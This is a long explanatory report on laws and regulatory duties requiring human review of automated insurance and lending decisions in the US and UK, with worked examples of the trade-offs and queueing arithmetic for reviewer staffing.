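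| Alabama SB 63 | AI may not decide alone; the insurer must disclose its use | 1 October 2026 |
| Colorado HB 26-1139 | A qualified professional must review a refusal that AI proposes on medical necessity | 1 January 2027 |
| Georgia SB 444 | Coverage decisions may not rest solely on AI or other software | 1 January 2027 |
| Utah SB 319 | The reviewer of a refusal must use independent medical judgement; the insurer must disclose its use of AI | 1 January 2027 |
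| Illinois SB 3114 | A person must make or review every decision to downcode a claim | 1 January 2028 |

*Downcoding* means paying a doctor's bill as if it were for a cheaper service. The Illinois law covers this practice, which a rule limited to outright refusals would miss. Indiana also passed a law on downcoding in March 2026. It requires a person to look at the patient's medical record before an insurer relies solely on an automated tool to downcode a bill on grounds of medical necessity, according to Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* (2026).

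Sheila Lieder, one of the Colorado law's sponsors, says in EIN Presswire's *Polis Signs Bill to Strengthen AI Guardrails in Healthcare* that insurers can use AI to speed up approvals but cannot use it alone to refuse coverage. Georgia's law is worded more broadly, since a "coverage decision" could be an approval, but its sponsor has also presented it as a check on refusals.

The laws differ most in what they require of the reviewer. A ban on relying "solely" on AI still allows the kind of signing that ProPublica described. While SB 444 was in committee, Georgia state representative Todd Jones said a clinician could review a refusal "for a microsecond" and sign every one, according to WSB-TV's *Lawmakers want to limit how health insurance companies use AI*. Arizona and Utah come closer to preventing this by requiring independent medical judgement, though an insurer's records would have to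 show that the judgement took place. The American Medical Association quotes Texas law as barring an automated system from making an adverse determination "wholly or partly" while permitting software for administrative support, which leaves open when support becomes part of the decision.

These protections have two large gaps. KFF notes that most of the state laws cover only decisions about medical necessity. If software refuses a claim because it wrongly classifies the treatment as one the plan excludes, the insurer may lawfully send the refusal before anyone has read it. The laws also mostly don't apply to self-insured plans, in which employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves, because federal law generally exempts these plans from state insurance rules. Most Americans with insurance through an employer are in such plans. Federal rules entitle them to a "full and fair" review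 of their claims, but no regulator has yet explained what that means when AI is used.

### Florida's House Bill 527

HB 527, the Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to mandatory human reviews of insurance claim denials* (2026), is the most detailed design for requiring human review only when a decision goes against the claimant, but it never became law. Its final text would have covered health, property, car and workers' compensation insurance. AI could have recommended any outcome, and insurers could have approved claims automatically, but only a *qualified human professional* could have refused all or part of a claim or reduced the payment.

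The bill defined this professional as someone with authority under Florida's insurance code to adjust or deny a claim, and permission to use it on the claim in question. Because the definition was based on authority rather than expertise, it would have excluded a temporary clerk with no power to settle claims. Unlike many of the health-insurance laws, it did not require a doctor for medical cases.

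If AI had helped to process the claim, the professional had to analyse the facts and the policy terms independently of the AI, check the accuracy of its output, and decide that the claim was not payable or that the payment should be lower. In the burst-pipe case, the handler would have had to read the policy, look at the photographs of both carpets and work out what the insurer owed, rather than just check that £900 less the £250 excess makes £650. But the bill did not require her to finish her own analysis before she saw the software's figure, so the £900 could still have influenced her.

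It was also unclear whether "reduce" covered deducting an excess. If it did, a person would have had to handle almost every home claim. Otherwise, in the case of the customer who claimed £1,400 and was owed £1,150 after the excess, the £1,150 could have gone out automatically and only the £650 would have needed a reviewer. The second reading fits the purpose of the bill better.

For each refusal or reduction, the insurer had to record who made the decision, when, and on what basis, including any information the AI provided. These records could have exposed token review. If a reviewer spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal, the log would show 300 refusals in six minutes, and a regulator could see the problem without understanding the software. The letter to the claimant had to give contact details and an identifying code for the professional, though not a name, and state that AI was not the sole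 basis for the decision. Insurers also had to explain in their claims manuals how they used AI and how they complied.

The penalties were modest. A Florida House of Representatives committee staff analysis, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2025), puts the fine for a workers' compensation carrier at up to $2,500 per non-wilful violation, capped at $10,000 for violations arising from the same action. If a regulator treated a batch of 5,000 refusals as one action, the maximum fine would be $2 per refusal. Wilful violations carried fines of up to $20,000 each, capped at $100,000. Other insurers would have faced the insurance code's general penalties.

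The bill's December 2025 version covered algorithms as well as AI. It defined an algorithm as a clearly specified mathematical process that uses rules to produce prescribed results, which describes almost any calculation. In February 2026 a committee removed the word "algorithm" to make clear that the bill was about claims decisions and not underwriting or general technology, according to Healthesystems' *Florida Advances AI Oversight in Insurance and Work Comp Claims* (2026). That reason is a little hard to understand, because the bill's duties already applied only to claims.

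The deletion affected claims more than underwriting. A qualified professional still had to make every refusal, whatever software the insurer used, but now had to analyse the claim independently and check the output only if AI or machine learning had assisted. An insurer with a system like PxDx could have argued that matching codes against a list is neither AI nor machine learning, so its staff could approve refusals without the fuller review. The bill's broad definition of AI might have defeated that argument, but the earlier wording would clearly have covered such a system.

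Insurers opposed the bill even after the sponsor made concessions. Saunders (2025), in *Florida House panel approves insurance AI restriction proposal*, reports that three trade groups feared it would slow the resolution of claims and considered existing law on fair claims handling sufficient. Robert Passmore of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association said that AI can reduce errors (Insurance Journal, *Florida House Panel Passes Bill Requiring Human Touch on Claims Denials*, 2025). A business lobby group objected in AIF's *Daily Legislative Brief from March 5, 2026* (2026) that more documentation, disclosure and manual review would raise costs.

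The bill did not delay claims that the insurer paid in full, which weakens the objection about speed. The objection is stronger for partial payments, because a customer might wait days for money that the software could have sent at once. The bill did not say whether an insurer could reduce this delay by paying the undisputed part immediately and holding only the rest.

Hospitals and doctors supported the bill. Its sponsor, Hillary Cassel, a lawyer who represents policyholders, said she proposed it partly because of reports about UnitedHealth's refusals. Florida's insurance commissioner asked for disclosure, audits and a human who understands the system, but not for human approval of every refusal.

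The House passed the bill by 108 votes to 0 on 5 March 2026. Eight days later it died in the Senate's Rules Committee, according to the bill history in the Florida Senate's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026). The Senate's own version died in another committee the same day.

Other states may adopt Florida's design. The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), which drafts model laws for states to copy, based a proposal on an earlier Florida bill that also failed. The June 2025 draft of NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Insurers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes the same duties of independent analysis and record-keeping, and keeps the word "algorithm".

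### Underwriting and pricing

For underwriting, regulators mostly examine the system instead of requiring a person to approve each result. The main US text is a model bulletin adopted on 4 December 2023 by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which state regulators coordinate. KFF reports that at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by April 2026. The bulletin covers every stage of insurance, including claims, and states that existing laws on unfair practices and discrimination apply to decisions that AI makes or supports. It instructs insurers to adopt written policies and controls, and says regulators may ask for evidence of testing and audits. An insurer can meet these expectations even if its software refuses applicants without human review. The EU's AI Act takes the same approach to life and health insurance.

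Nearly a third of the health insurers in an NAIC survey did not regularly test their models for bias, according to Fenwick's *Tracking the Evolution of AI Insurance Regulation*. During 2026 a group of states has been piloting an NAIC evaluation tool, a set of questions examiners can ask insurers about their AI systems. Regulators disagree about whether to add new rules. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*, the consumer advocate Kochenburger argues that AI will always be changing, so waiting for more information could delay new rules indefinitely.

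There are good reasons to treat claims differently from applications for cover. A claimant has already paid for her cover, and if the policy applies, a refusal takes away something the insurer owes her. She cannot take a claim for a burst pipe to another insurer. An applicant refused a new policy usually has no right to it and can apply elsewhere.

A reviewer can also do more with a claim than with a premium. A claim file describes an event and includes some evidence and the contract, so a careful reader can often work out the right answer. A premium is an estimate based on many similar customers, and testing is a better way to find errors that affect a whole group of them. If a model sets premiums 6% too high for drivers in one district, a reviewer can't tell from any single file, but a comparison of premiums and claims across 5,000 policies might reveal it.

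The volume of quotes also makes review difficult. A hypothetical insurer producing 100,000 quotes a day through price comparison sites would need more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts to review each quote for one minute. It would also be hard to decide which quotes to hold, because customers seeking quotes don't request a particular price, whereas claimants ask for a definite sum.

These arguments are strong for pricing but much weaker for refusals of cover. A life insurer may turn someone down because her medical record contains another patient's diagnosis, and a home insurer may decline to renew a policy because an aerial photograph shows a roof that the owner has since replaced. A person could find either factual error in a single file. The customer may also struggle to get cover elsewhere if other insurers use the same data.

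The preamble to a bill in the Hawaii State Legislature (2026) describes a possible remedy for the roof case, based on national work on standards for insurers that refuse renewal solely because of aerial images. The insurer would have to provide dated images, give clear notice, and let the owner fix the problem or show that the image is wrong before the policy ends. This would delay the decision, as a review gate would, but it relies on the owner to find the mistake, since she knows the state of her roof.

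## What do consumer-protection duties ask of a review gate?

Consumer-protection duties cover wrong refusals, loans that borrowers can't afford, and delays in giving customers an answer. A firm can therefore breach them by releasing a decision too soon or by holding it too long. These duties are broader and vaguer than a law that requires a person to sign off on refusals, so the firm usually has to work out for itself which decisions to hold and for how long.

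### The Consumer Duty

Since 31 July 2023, the UK's Consumer Duty has applied to products on sale. Its central requirement is that firms deliver good outcomes. Three general rules expand on this by requiring firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover four "outcomes": products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support. The FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* (2022) explains how the regulator interprets the Duty.

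None of these rules requires a person to approve an individual decision. TLT's *Automated Decisions, Human Consequences* (2026), a law firm's guide for insurers, points out that the Duty applies equally to automated and human decisions. A lender can't excuse a bad refusal by blaming the software or by showing that an employee approved it. The Duty holds a firm to the standard reasonably expected of a prudent firm in the same business that understands its customers. The Duty covers applicants as well as existing customers, and can cover people the firm turns down.

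A company that only supplies IT systems or factual information to the deciding firm falls outside the Duty, so a lender cannot pass its responsibility to a software vendor. A credit bureau that sells raw credit files probably falls outside too. It is less clear whether the Duty covers a bureau whose score effectively determines the refusal, for much the same reason that the CJEU treated SCHUFA's score as a decision.

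### The three general rules at the gate

Good faith means honesty, fair and open dealing, and consistency with what customers can reasonably expect. A lender would fall short if it told a refused applicant that a specialist had reviewed her case when a clerk had cleared it in 18 seconds. The FCA also considers a firm unlikely to be able to act in good faith if its incentives are likely to harm customers. An insurer creates such an incentive when it marks down claims handlers for every payment they increase.

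Harm is foreseeable if a prudent firm, acting reasonably, could have predicted it. *FCA Board Focuses on AI*, by Davis, Maclean and colleagues, reports that the FCA's board wondered how anyone could "foresee harm" from AI. A review gate makes harm easier to foresee, because each override records something the software got wrong. Suppose handlers at a home insurer correct 15 low offers in a month because the model never received some of the photographs. If they catch 60% of these cases, another 10 customers were underpaid. From then on the insurer can hardly call the harm unforeseeable. The FCA expects a firm that discovers a harm later to reduce it, for example by changing the product's design, so the insurer should repair the photograph upload instead of relying on its handlers to catch the fault.

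Delay can also be a foreseeable harm. When the FCA published the final rules, Mortgage Solutions' *Consumer duty lenders must flag service delays creating poor outcomes* (2022) reported that lenders would have to flag delays that led to poor outcomes or extra cost. The FCA also tells firms to consider whether they do the same work faster when it benefits them than when it benefits the customer. A lender should consider this if it releases profitable approvals in seconds but leaves proposed refusals in a queue for a week. The wait helps refused applicants only if the review has a realistic chance of changing the decision.

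According to the guidance, some friction is good for customers, such as a pause that lets them understand and compare their options. A review gate rarely provides such a pause, because an applicant whose file is in a queue has not seen an offer and so has nothing to think over. A lender that wants to give her time to reflect should show her the terms first.

Under the rule on financial objectives, a reviewer can help a customer even when the refusal is right. The FCA says a firm that declines a customer should consider what information or support it could offer, and suggests a MoneyHelper guide for people refused credit. Travel insurers must, in certain circumstances, direct people with existing medical conditions to a list of specialist insurers. Software can add a link to every refusal, but a reviewer who has read the file can choose one that suits the customer.

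### The four outcomes

A review gate helps least with the products and services outcome, because those rules generally apply to a product's whole target market (the group of customers the firm designed it for), while a reviewer sees one customer at a time. The FCA gives the example of gadget insurance, whose target market should exclude people already covered by their home contents policy. If software sells it to them anyway, a gate that reviews only refusals will miss the harm, because these customers were accepted.

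Price and value is about whether the price is reasonable for what the customer gets, and review adds to a firm's costs. A £6 review is a negligible cost on a £5,000 loan. On a £200 loan that earns £30 in interest, it takes a fifth of the income, and the lender may pass the cost on to borrowers.

Consumer understanding requires that customers get information in time to act on it. A customer whose case is on hold should know that the firm has not yet decided, when it expects to, and how to withdraw. Consumer support requires that customers can get help and pursue their interests without unreasonable barriers. A hold becomes such a barrier if the reviewer is waiting for a payslip that nobody has asked the customer to send.

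### When an approval does the harm

Paying an insurance claim in full does the claimant no harm, so it makes sense for a gate to review only the claims that are denied or partly paid. Approving a loan can harm the customer, who has to pay it back.

Under CONC 5.2A of the FCA's consumer credit rules, a lender must make a reasonable assessment of a customer's creditworthiness before entering into a regulated credit agreement, and must be able to show that it took proper account of the result. The assessment covers two risks. *Credit risk* is the lender's risk that the customer will not repay on time. *Affordability risk* is the customer's risk that she can repay only by borrowing more, missing other payments, or seriously damaging her finances.

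A credit score mainly measures the risk that a borrower won't repay the lender. A borrower who pays every instalment by leaving her council tax unpaid looks like a good customer in the lender's records. When the lender builds its next scorecard from those records, it will rate people like her as good customers too.

A gate that holds only refusals does not fulfil a lender's duties to its customers, because it misses unaffordable loans that software approves. In the refer-band example, software approved 5,500 applications a month without human review. If 2% of those loans were unaffordable, 110 people would take on debts they should not have, and the gate would catch none of those loans. Reviewing refusals could also add unaffordable loans. If staff reviewed all 2,500 low-scoring refusals, and 2,400 of those were right, a 5% spoil rate would mean 120 wrongly approved loans, some of them unaffordable.

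The lender also does not have to hold every approval for review. Checks under CONC 5.2A must be proportionate to the case, including the size and cost of the loan and what the lender knows about the customer, but a person does not have to carry them out. A lender could estimate spending automatically from bank transactions and hold only the files where that estimate conflicts with the application form. If a lender breaches CONC 5.2A and this causes a borrower loss, the borrower can sue for damages, which is not possible for a breach of the Consumer Duty itself.

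### Prompt and fair claims

The main conduct rule for insurance claims is the FCA's ICOBS 8.1.1. Under this rule, insurers must handle claims promptly and fairly, help policyholders to claim, keep them informed, and pay promptly once both sides have agreed terms. They must not reject claims unreasonably.

In the burst-pipe case, the software could have paid £650 within minutes, but that would have been unfair because the customer was owed £1,150. The handler who found the missing photographs made the payment fair but slower. UK insurance contracts also include an implied term requiring the insurer to pay within a reasonable time, which includes reasonable time to investigate and assess the claim. An afternoon spent tracing photographs is investigation, but a week's delay because a handler is on holiday is much harder to describe that way.

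The insurer can avoid part of this conflict by paying the £650 at once and holding only the decision on the second carpet for review. It would have to tell the customer that more may follow, or she might reasonably take the payment as final and stop asking.

### Where the Duty comes under strain

Mills's July 2026 review for the FCA's board considers how effective existing rules would be as AI takes over more tasks. He judges that the Consumer Duty works well while people use AI as a tool, work alongside it or take its recommendations. He expects difficulty to begin when AI prepares actions for a person to approve, as at a review gate. He sees "increasing complexity" at that stage, and a "pressure point" once AI acts within limits while people only monitor it.

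His reasons are that firms will find it harder to show that customers consented and understood, and that products were suitable and offered fair value. More autonomous AI might make thousands of small decisions for a customer after she consents once, and she could lose money before she notices.

These reasons apply more to an AI system that manages someone's savings than to one that decides on a loan. A loan refusal is a single decision on a known date, and the lender can count its refusals, test them and compare them between groups. Lenders were also refusing loans automatically long before the Duty existed. The concern is stronger for pricing, where Mills expects it to become harder to tell harmless personalisation from charging some people more without giving them anything extra.

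Mills's ratings are judgements informed by submissions and meetings, not results of tests. Respondents, including firms, supported keeping the Duty but wanted the FCA to clarify how firms can prove good outcomes.

### The FCA's October 2026 paper

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement*. The paper contains 20 short case studies but creates no new requirements, according to a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). It covers AI that supports staff decisions as well as AI that acts alone, so a lender can't exclude its scorecard by calling it advisory.

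Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports the FCA's warning that adding a human reviewer does not automatically reduce risk. Firms can rely too heavily on manual checks and take false comfort from them while faults in the model remain, and oversight can become a box-ticking exercise. If a firm depends on a person stepping in to prevent bad outcomes, the FCA wants it to consider changing the model or how the model is used, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). The insurer with the missing photographs depends on a reviewer in this way.

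Good practice includes testing outcomes for different kinds of consumer and monitoring them once the system is live, as National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* explains. A firm with a gate should test the software and its reviewers together, because customers get the combined result. The software might propose refusals at the same rate for two groups, while reviewers overturn more of them for customers confident enough to phone. Testing the software alone would not reveal this. The FCA also found that some firms lacked a structured approach to testing and governance, which left gaps in their records.

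According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), poor practice included excluding vulnerable customers by default and putting them through inflexible automated processes. One firm did better by keeping a live list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot used to flag people who might need a human adviser.

A lender could use a similar list to decide which files to hold, but it would have to be selective. Around half of UK adults show at least one characteristic of vulnerability, according to FCA findings on payments firms summarised in Legal 500's *Consumer Duty And Vulnerable Customers* (2026). If applicants resemble the population, a lender that held every such file would review about 5,000 of 10,000 applications and make vulnerable people wait longest.

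A gate may also provide the wrong kind of human help. In research for The Payments Association, a trade body, vulnerable customers were more than three times as likely as others to give up on a payment or banking task because a digital or AI tool did not suit them. *AI, Vulnerability and Customer Outcomes*, a Mondaq article whose contributor took part in the research, reports that these customers wanted easier access to a person. The finding concerns abandoned tasks rather than wrong decisions, and a reviewer who reads the file without speaking to the customer does not provide that access.

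Firms may also have to report errors caught at the gate to the regulator. According to Legal 500, the FCA has confirmed that its major-incident reporting rules will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. If a faulty data feed produces 500 wrong refusals one morning and reviewers stop them all, the lender has had a near-miss in the ordinary sense, but whether it must report this will depend on what counts as significant.

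### Hong Kong and the United States

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the territory's banks, has come closer to requesting a gate. In a circular of 19 August 2024 on customer-facing generative AI (software that produces text or other content), it asked banks to keep a "human in the loop" during early deployment, so that a person controlled decisions and ensured that the output was accurate and not misleading. It also asked banks to let customers opt out or ask for human intervention where possible, and to give them a way to request a review where it was not.

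An instruction to have a human reviewer is easier to check than a general duty to produce good outcomes, because the supervisor only has to confirm that the bank has a reviewer. But a bank could comply on paper with a reviewer who approves everything. The circular would not cover a conventional credit scorecard, which generates no content. It also leaves banks to judge when the early stage is over.

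US federal law prohibits unfair, deceptive or abusive practices in consumer finance and leaves most insurance to the states. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Repeated wrong refusals could meet this test, because applicants cannot avoid errors they cannot see, but a lender without a review gate could argue that faster decisions benefit everyone else. Promising human review but providing only a token version could be deceptive. Abusive practices include taking unreasonable advantage of customers' inability to protect their own interests.

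The US prohibition is narrower than the UK Duty because it requires a firm only to avoid the forbidden practices, not to act to deliver good outcomes. Breaking it can still be costly. In December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Wells Fargo to pay $3.7 billion over many failings, including wrongly denying thousands of mortgage modifications, which are changed terms for borrowers in difficulty. Some of the borrowers who were denied lost their homes, and the bureau said the bank had known about the problem for years. The prohibition did not require a person to sign each refusal, but a firm that knowingly leaves a fault in place would struggle to defend itself in either country.

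### An urgent loan, held for two days

Suppose a woman applies on Monday morning for £400 to repair the car she drives to work. (The figures are invented.) She would repay £125 a month for four months. She mentions on the form that she has just returned to work after being off sick with depression. The software uses three payslips from before her illness, calculates that she has £180 a month left after rent, bills and debts, and proposes to approve the loan. But her last wage payment was £1,100 instead of the usual £1,600, which triggers a hold. On Wednesday morning a reviewer opens the file, phones her, and settles the matter in 20 minutes.

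The affordability rules give the lender a good reason to hold the file. If the borrower's pay stays at £1,100, she is £320 short each month before any repayment. The lender has the newer wage figure, so an assessment based only on the old payslips would be hard to call reasonable. She could withdraw from the loan within 14 days, but she would have to return £400 that the garage already has. Data-protection law may also support the hold. Her illness is health data, so if it affects the decision, the lender may need either to involve a person or to get her explicit consent.

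But she earns £90 a shift and cannot get to work without the car. Missing two shifts would cost her £180, more than the £100 she would pay in interest. She might also borrow from a more expensive lender on Monday afternoon, in which case the hold would not have protected her. If a lender holds files because people disclose an illness, others will learn not to mention theirs, and the lender may face a discrimination claim. A hold triggered by the drop in pay is easier to justify.

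Suppose the lender holds 100 such proposed approvals, 20 of them unaffordable. At the usual rates, reviewers stop 12 of those and wrongly refuse 4 of the other 80 applicants. If each unaffordable loan would have cost the borrower £700 and each wrong refusal costs the applicant £300, review saves customers £7,200 overall. If 40 of the 100 applicants each lose two shifts while they wait, their lost pay cancels out that saving.

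This sum can show whether the lender is reviewing quickly enough, but it can't justify skipping the affordability assessment, which the lender must make however urgent the loan is. Here the review took 20 minutes and the queue took two days, so the duties support the review but count heavily against the wait. The lender could have told her about the hold on Monday, asked for her latest payslip through the app, and had a reviewer ready to look at urgent files the same day. The two-day wait would be easier to defend if the lender had asked at once and was waiting for her employer to confirm her hours.

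The lender should record what triggered the hold, what the software proposed and why the reviewer agreed or disagreed. It should also record when the application arrived, when the reviewer opened it and when the decision went out, because a single figure of "two days" would not show how little of that time was spent on review. The file should include what the lender told the customer and what help it offered. The FCA criticised some payments firms because they could not show how the vulnerabilities they had identified led to tailored support, and a lender could easily have the same problem.

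Across many cases, the lender should compare vulnerable customers with everyone else on waiting times, overrides and later missed payments. It should also count the applicants who withdraw while their files are on hold. Applicants who give up and borrow elsewhere won't appear among the approvals or refusals, and they probably won't complain.

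## What does holding a decision cost in time and money?

A firm pays for the minutes a reviewer spends on a file. The customer waits for the review and for the time the file spends in the queue. The woman who applied for £400 to repair her car waited two days for a 20-minute review, and the lender paid only for the 20 minutes.

### Who pays

Reviewers' pay is the easiest cost to measure because it is recorded in the firm's payroll. The firm may pass this cost on in higher prices.

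A lender can also lose the loan by holding a decision. If the applicant gives up, the lender loses the interest it would have earned, and it has already paid for her credit file. She has to apply again elsewhere. The applicants who leave may well be the better risks, since they are the ones other lenders will accept.

Offers can lapse during a hold. A dealer may keep a car for a buyer only until Friday, and a mortgage lender may guarantee an interest rate for a fixed number of weeks. If rates have risen by the time the guarantee ends, the borrower may pay the higher rate for years. Insurance quotes expire too, and a customer whose old policy ends while her application is waiting for review may have no cover for a few days.

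When payment on a water damage claim is late, the claimant has to find the money for new carpets herself. The insurer keeps its cash for longer, but the delay can increase what it owes if the policy covers a hotel until the house is dry.

The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), notes that when automated decisions go wrong, the delay, stress or unfair outcomes often fall on individuals rather than on the organisation that uses the system. It suggests that clearer expectations, including timely human intervention before a decision is applied, could shift some of that burden back to the organisation. A slow review only partly does this, because the firm chooses how many reviewers to employ but the customer does most of the waiting.

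### Why waits grow so sharply

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications in a seven-hour working day and holds 12% of them, or 120, for review (these figures are invented). A review takes 20 minutes on average, so the cases need 40 hours of work. Six reviewers supply 42 hours, so they are busy 95% of the time, and the average file waits about 61 minutes before anyone opens it. A seventh reviewer cuts that wait to about 8 minutes.

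Cases queue because they don't arrive evenly, and reviewers can't save idle time from quiet periods for busy ones. Six reviewers can finish 18 cases an hour while an average of 17.14 arrive, which leaves capacity for less than one extra case an hour. If ten more cases than usual arrive by chance, the team needs nearly 12 working hours to clear them. Seven reviewers can finish 21 an hour and clear the same ten cases in about two and a half hours.

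The standard formula for this kind of queue gives the average wait as

*W* = *C* / (*nμ* − *λ*)

Here *n* is the number of reviewers, *μ* is the number of cases each can finish in an hour (3), and *λ* is the number that arrive in an hour (120 / 7 = 17.14). The denominator is the team's spare capacity. *C* is the chance that a new case finds every reviewer busy. The average number of reviewers at work is *a* = *λ*/*μ* = 5.71, and *C* = *T* / (*S* + *T*), where *T* = (*a*ⁿ / *n*!) × *n* / (*n* − *a*) and *S* is the sum of *a*ᵏ / *k*! for *k* from 0 to *n* − 1.

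With six reviewers, *T* is 1,015.4 and *S* is 149.3, so *C* is 0.872. Dividing *C* by the spare capacity of 0.857 cases an hour gives an average wait of 1.017 hours, or 61 minutes. With seven, *C* is 0.521 and the spare capacity is 3.857 cases an hour, so the average wait is 0.135 hours, or 8 minutes. The seventh reviewer shortens the wait mainly by multiplying the spare capacity by four and a half, and also lowers the chance of having to wait by about two-fifths.

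| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Average wait | Cases that wait over an hour | Pay per day at £30 an hour | Pay per application received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 95% | 61 minutes | 37% | £1,260 | £1.26 |
| 7 | 82% | 8 minutes | 1% | £1,470 | £1.47 |
| 8 | 71% | 3 minutes | Under 0.1% | £1,680 | £1.68 |

The eighth reviewer costs as much as the seventh and saves the average customer only about five minutes.

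A team of six also has little spare capacity. If volume rises by 5%, 126 cases arrive each day, which is exactly what six people can review. The formula then divides by zero, and the queue grows without limit. Seven reviewers could handle the same rise with an average wait of about 12 minutes. If one of the six is sick for a day, about 15 cases go unreviewed, and the full team can clear only six of them a day.

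Small changes in the length of a review matter just as much. If a review took 21 minutes, perhaps because the lender asked for written reasons, six reviewers could no longer keep up. If it took 18 minutes, the average wait would fall from 61 minutes to about 13. A manager with a long queue and no money for another reviewer will be tempted to ask for faster reviews, although rushed reviewers may miss more errors.

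These results assume that cases arrive at random, at the same average rate all day, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. They also assume that all reviewers can handle any case, share one queue and take the oldest file first, and that no customer gives up. Unfinished cases carry over to the next morning, and waits are counted in working hours only. The figures are long-run, or steady-state, averages. A team that is 95% busy takes weeks to reach the steady state, so waits at a newly opened gate would at first be shorter than these figures.

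If every review took exactly 20 minutes, the wait with six reviewers would be roughly half as long. Evening applications are a more serious problem for an online lender. If the 120 cases arrived evenly over 24 hours, 85 would be in the queue when the office opened, and the average wait would be more than eight hours even without random variation. A seventh reviewer on the same day shift would barely change that. Splitting the original six into two consecutive shifts would bring the wait below five hours for the same number of paid hours.

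### The price of one review

At £30 an hour, a 20-minute review costs £10. The lender holds 12 of every 100 applications, so reviews cost £1.20 per application received. That covers only the time spent on files. The lender also pays reviewers while they wait for work, which raises the cost per application to £1.26 with six reviewers and £1.47 with seven, as shown in the table. Training, supervision, software and office space would add more.

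The cost depends mainly on how many cases the lender holds. Holding every application would cost £10 per application and require about 50 reviewers, not counting spare capacity.

The seventh reviewer costs £210 a day and saves the 120 customers a total of about 106 hours of waiting, so each hour saved costs about £2. If the lender expects to make £150 on each loan approved after review, she covers her cost once the shorter wait keeps two borrowers a day who would otherwise have left.

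Official estimates are little help in checking such sums. In its draft assessment, the ICO estimates that its new guidance will cost each organisation £111, which covers one manager reading it once. This assumes that the manager reads 14,184 words at 75 words a minute, which takes just over three hours, at £35 an hour. The hourly figure is the median wage for managers, directors and senior officials, £29, plus 22% for other employment costs. At £35 an hour, the review in the example would cost £11.67, or £1.40 per application received.

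The ICO calls £111 a conservative lower bound, because several teams at a large firm will need to read the guidance. The six reviewers in the example still cost more than that in an hour. The assessment also lists a saving of £4.7 million a year across businesses from a 20% cut in legal costs, but according to a footnote, that saving comes from the Data (Use and Access) Act, not the guidance. The ICO expects firms to spend more time on requests from individuals but gives no figure. It also does not estimate the cost of human review, which is likely to be the larger expense for many lenders.

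### How long the law lets a firm wait

In the United States, Regulation B gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant whether it has approved the loan, refused it or made a different offer, such as £3,000 to someone who asked for £5,000. An application is complete once the lender has the information it normally uses, including credit reports and anything extra it has asked the applicant for. Any time the application spends in a reviewer's queue after that counts towards the 30 days.

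If the reviewer finds that a payslip is missing, the lender can send a notice requesting it and setting a reasonable deadline. The lender has to send that notice, or a decision, within 30 days of receiving the incomplete application. A reviewer who first opens the file on day 29 leaves almost no time to send the notice.

California sets a similar limit for many insurance claims. An insurer must accept or deny a claim, in whole or in part, immediately after receiving proof of it, and no more than 40 calendar days later. If it needs longer, it must write to the claimant within the 40 days to explain what information it still needs and why, and must write again every 30 days. Once it accepts all or part of a claim, it must pay the undisputed amount within 30 days, even if it is still holding the disputed part for review.

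UK law requires insurers to pay consumer claims within a reasonable time, but it doesn't set a number of days. The requirement is an implied term under section 13A of the Insurance Act 2015 and covers policies taken out since May 2017. What is reasonable depends on the type of insurance, the size and complexity of the claim, the relevant regulatory rules, and factors outside the insurer's control. A policyholder can claim damages for losses caused by late payment, on top of the claim itself and any interest, and generally has one year from the date of payment to start proceedings.

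An insurer does not break this rule merely by withholding payment while it has reasonable grounds to dispute a claim, though its handling of the dispute can still count against it. That defence is hard to use when nobody has reviewed the claim. If the software has proposed £650 and the handler has not yet looked at it, the insurer has no grounds of its own for disputing the rest of the claim.

The fixed limits are far longer than the waits in the queue example, but waits can reach them if the team is overloaded. If a marketing campaign doubles held cases to 240 a day and the lender keeps six reviewers, the backlog grows by 114 cases a day. After about 22 working days, a new case waits 20 working days, or four weeks. Well before then, the delay could count as a foreseeable harm under the UK's Consumer Duty.

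### Faster mortgage lending

The best-known evidence on technology and lending speed comes from US mortgages. *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster, Plosser and colleagues, 2018) covers 2010 to 2016, when a few lenders began to let customers get preliminary approval entirely online, while others sent online applicants to a loan officer. The economists compared applications from the same neighbourhood in the same month and adjusted for differences such as income, loan size and property type.

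The online lenders took about 10 days less than the others from application to completion, or roughly 20% less time. In the economists' preferred calculations, the gap was 9.2 days for home purchases and 14.6 days for refinancing (replacing an existing mortgage). Fuster and colleagues (2019) again report a 20% gain in the journal version.

The economists tested whether faster lenders checked borrowers less carefully by looking at loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, the riskiest part of the market at the time. Default rates at the online lenders were about 25% lower after adjusting for credit scores. Some of the difference may be because safer borrowers chose to apply online, but the result doesn't support the idea that speed led to worse lending.

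The online lenders' speed advantage was probably not exaggerated by organised borrowers, who send in their paperwork quickly and might also prefer to apply online. Online lenders gained the most business in places where mortgages had been slow to begin with, and the gap in speed tended to widen when the economists accounted for more differences between borrowers.

The study does not show what a lender would gain by removing a review step, because the online lenders still employed underwriters. They saved time by collecting documents electronically, checking them automatically against employment and property records, and bringing staff together in central offices. One lender's online tool could approve an application in as little as eight minutes, but the average home purchase loan took 52 days to complete. Even with nine days saved, that leaves about six weeks. An hour in a reviewer's queue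 adds little to that, but it could lose the sale for a lender that offers credit at an online checkout.

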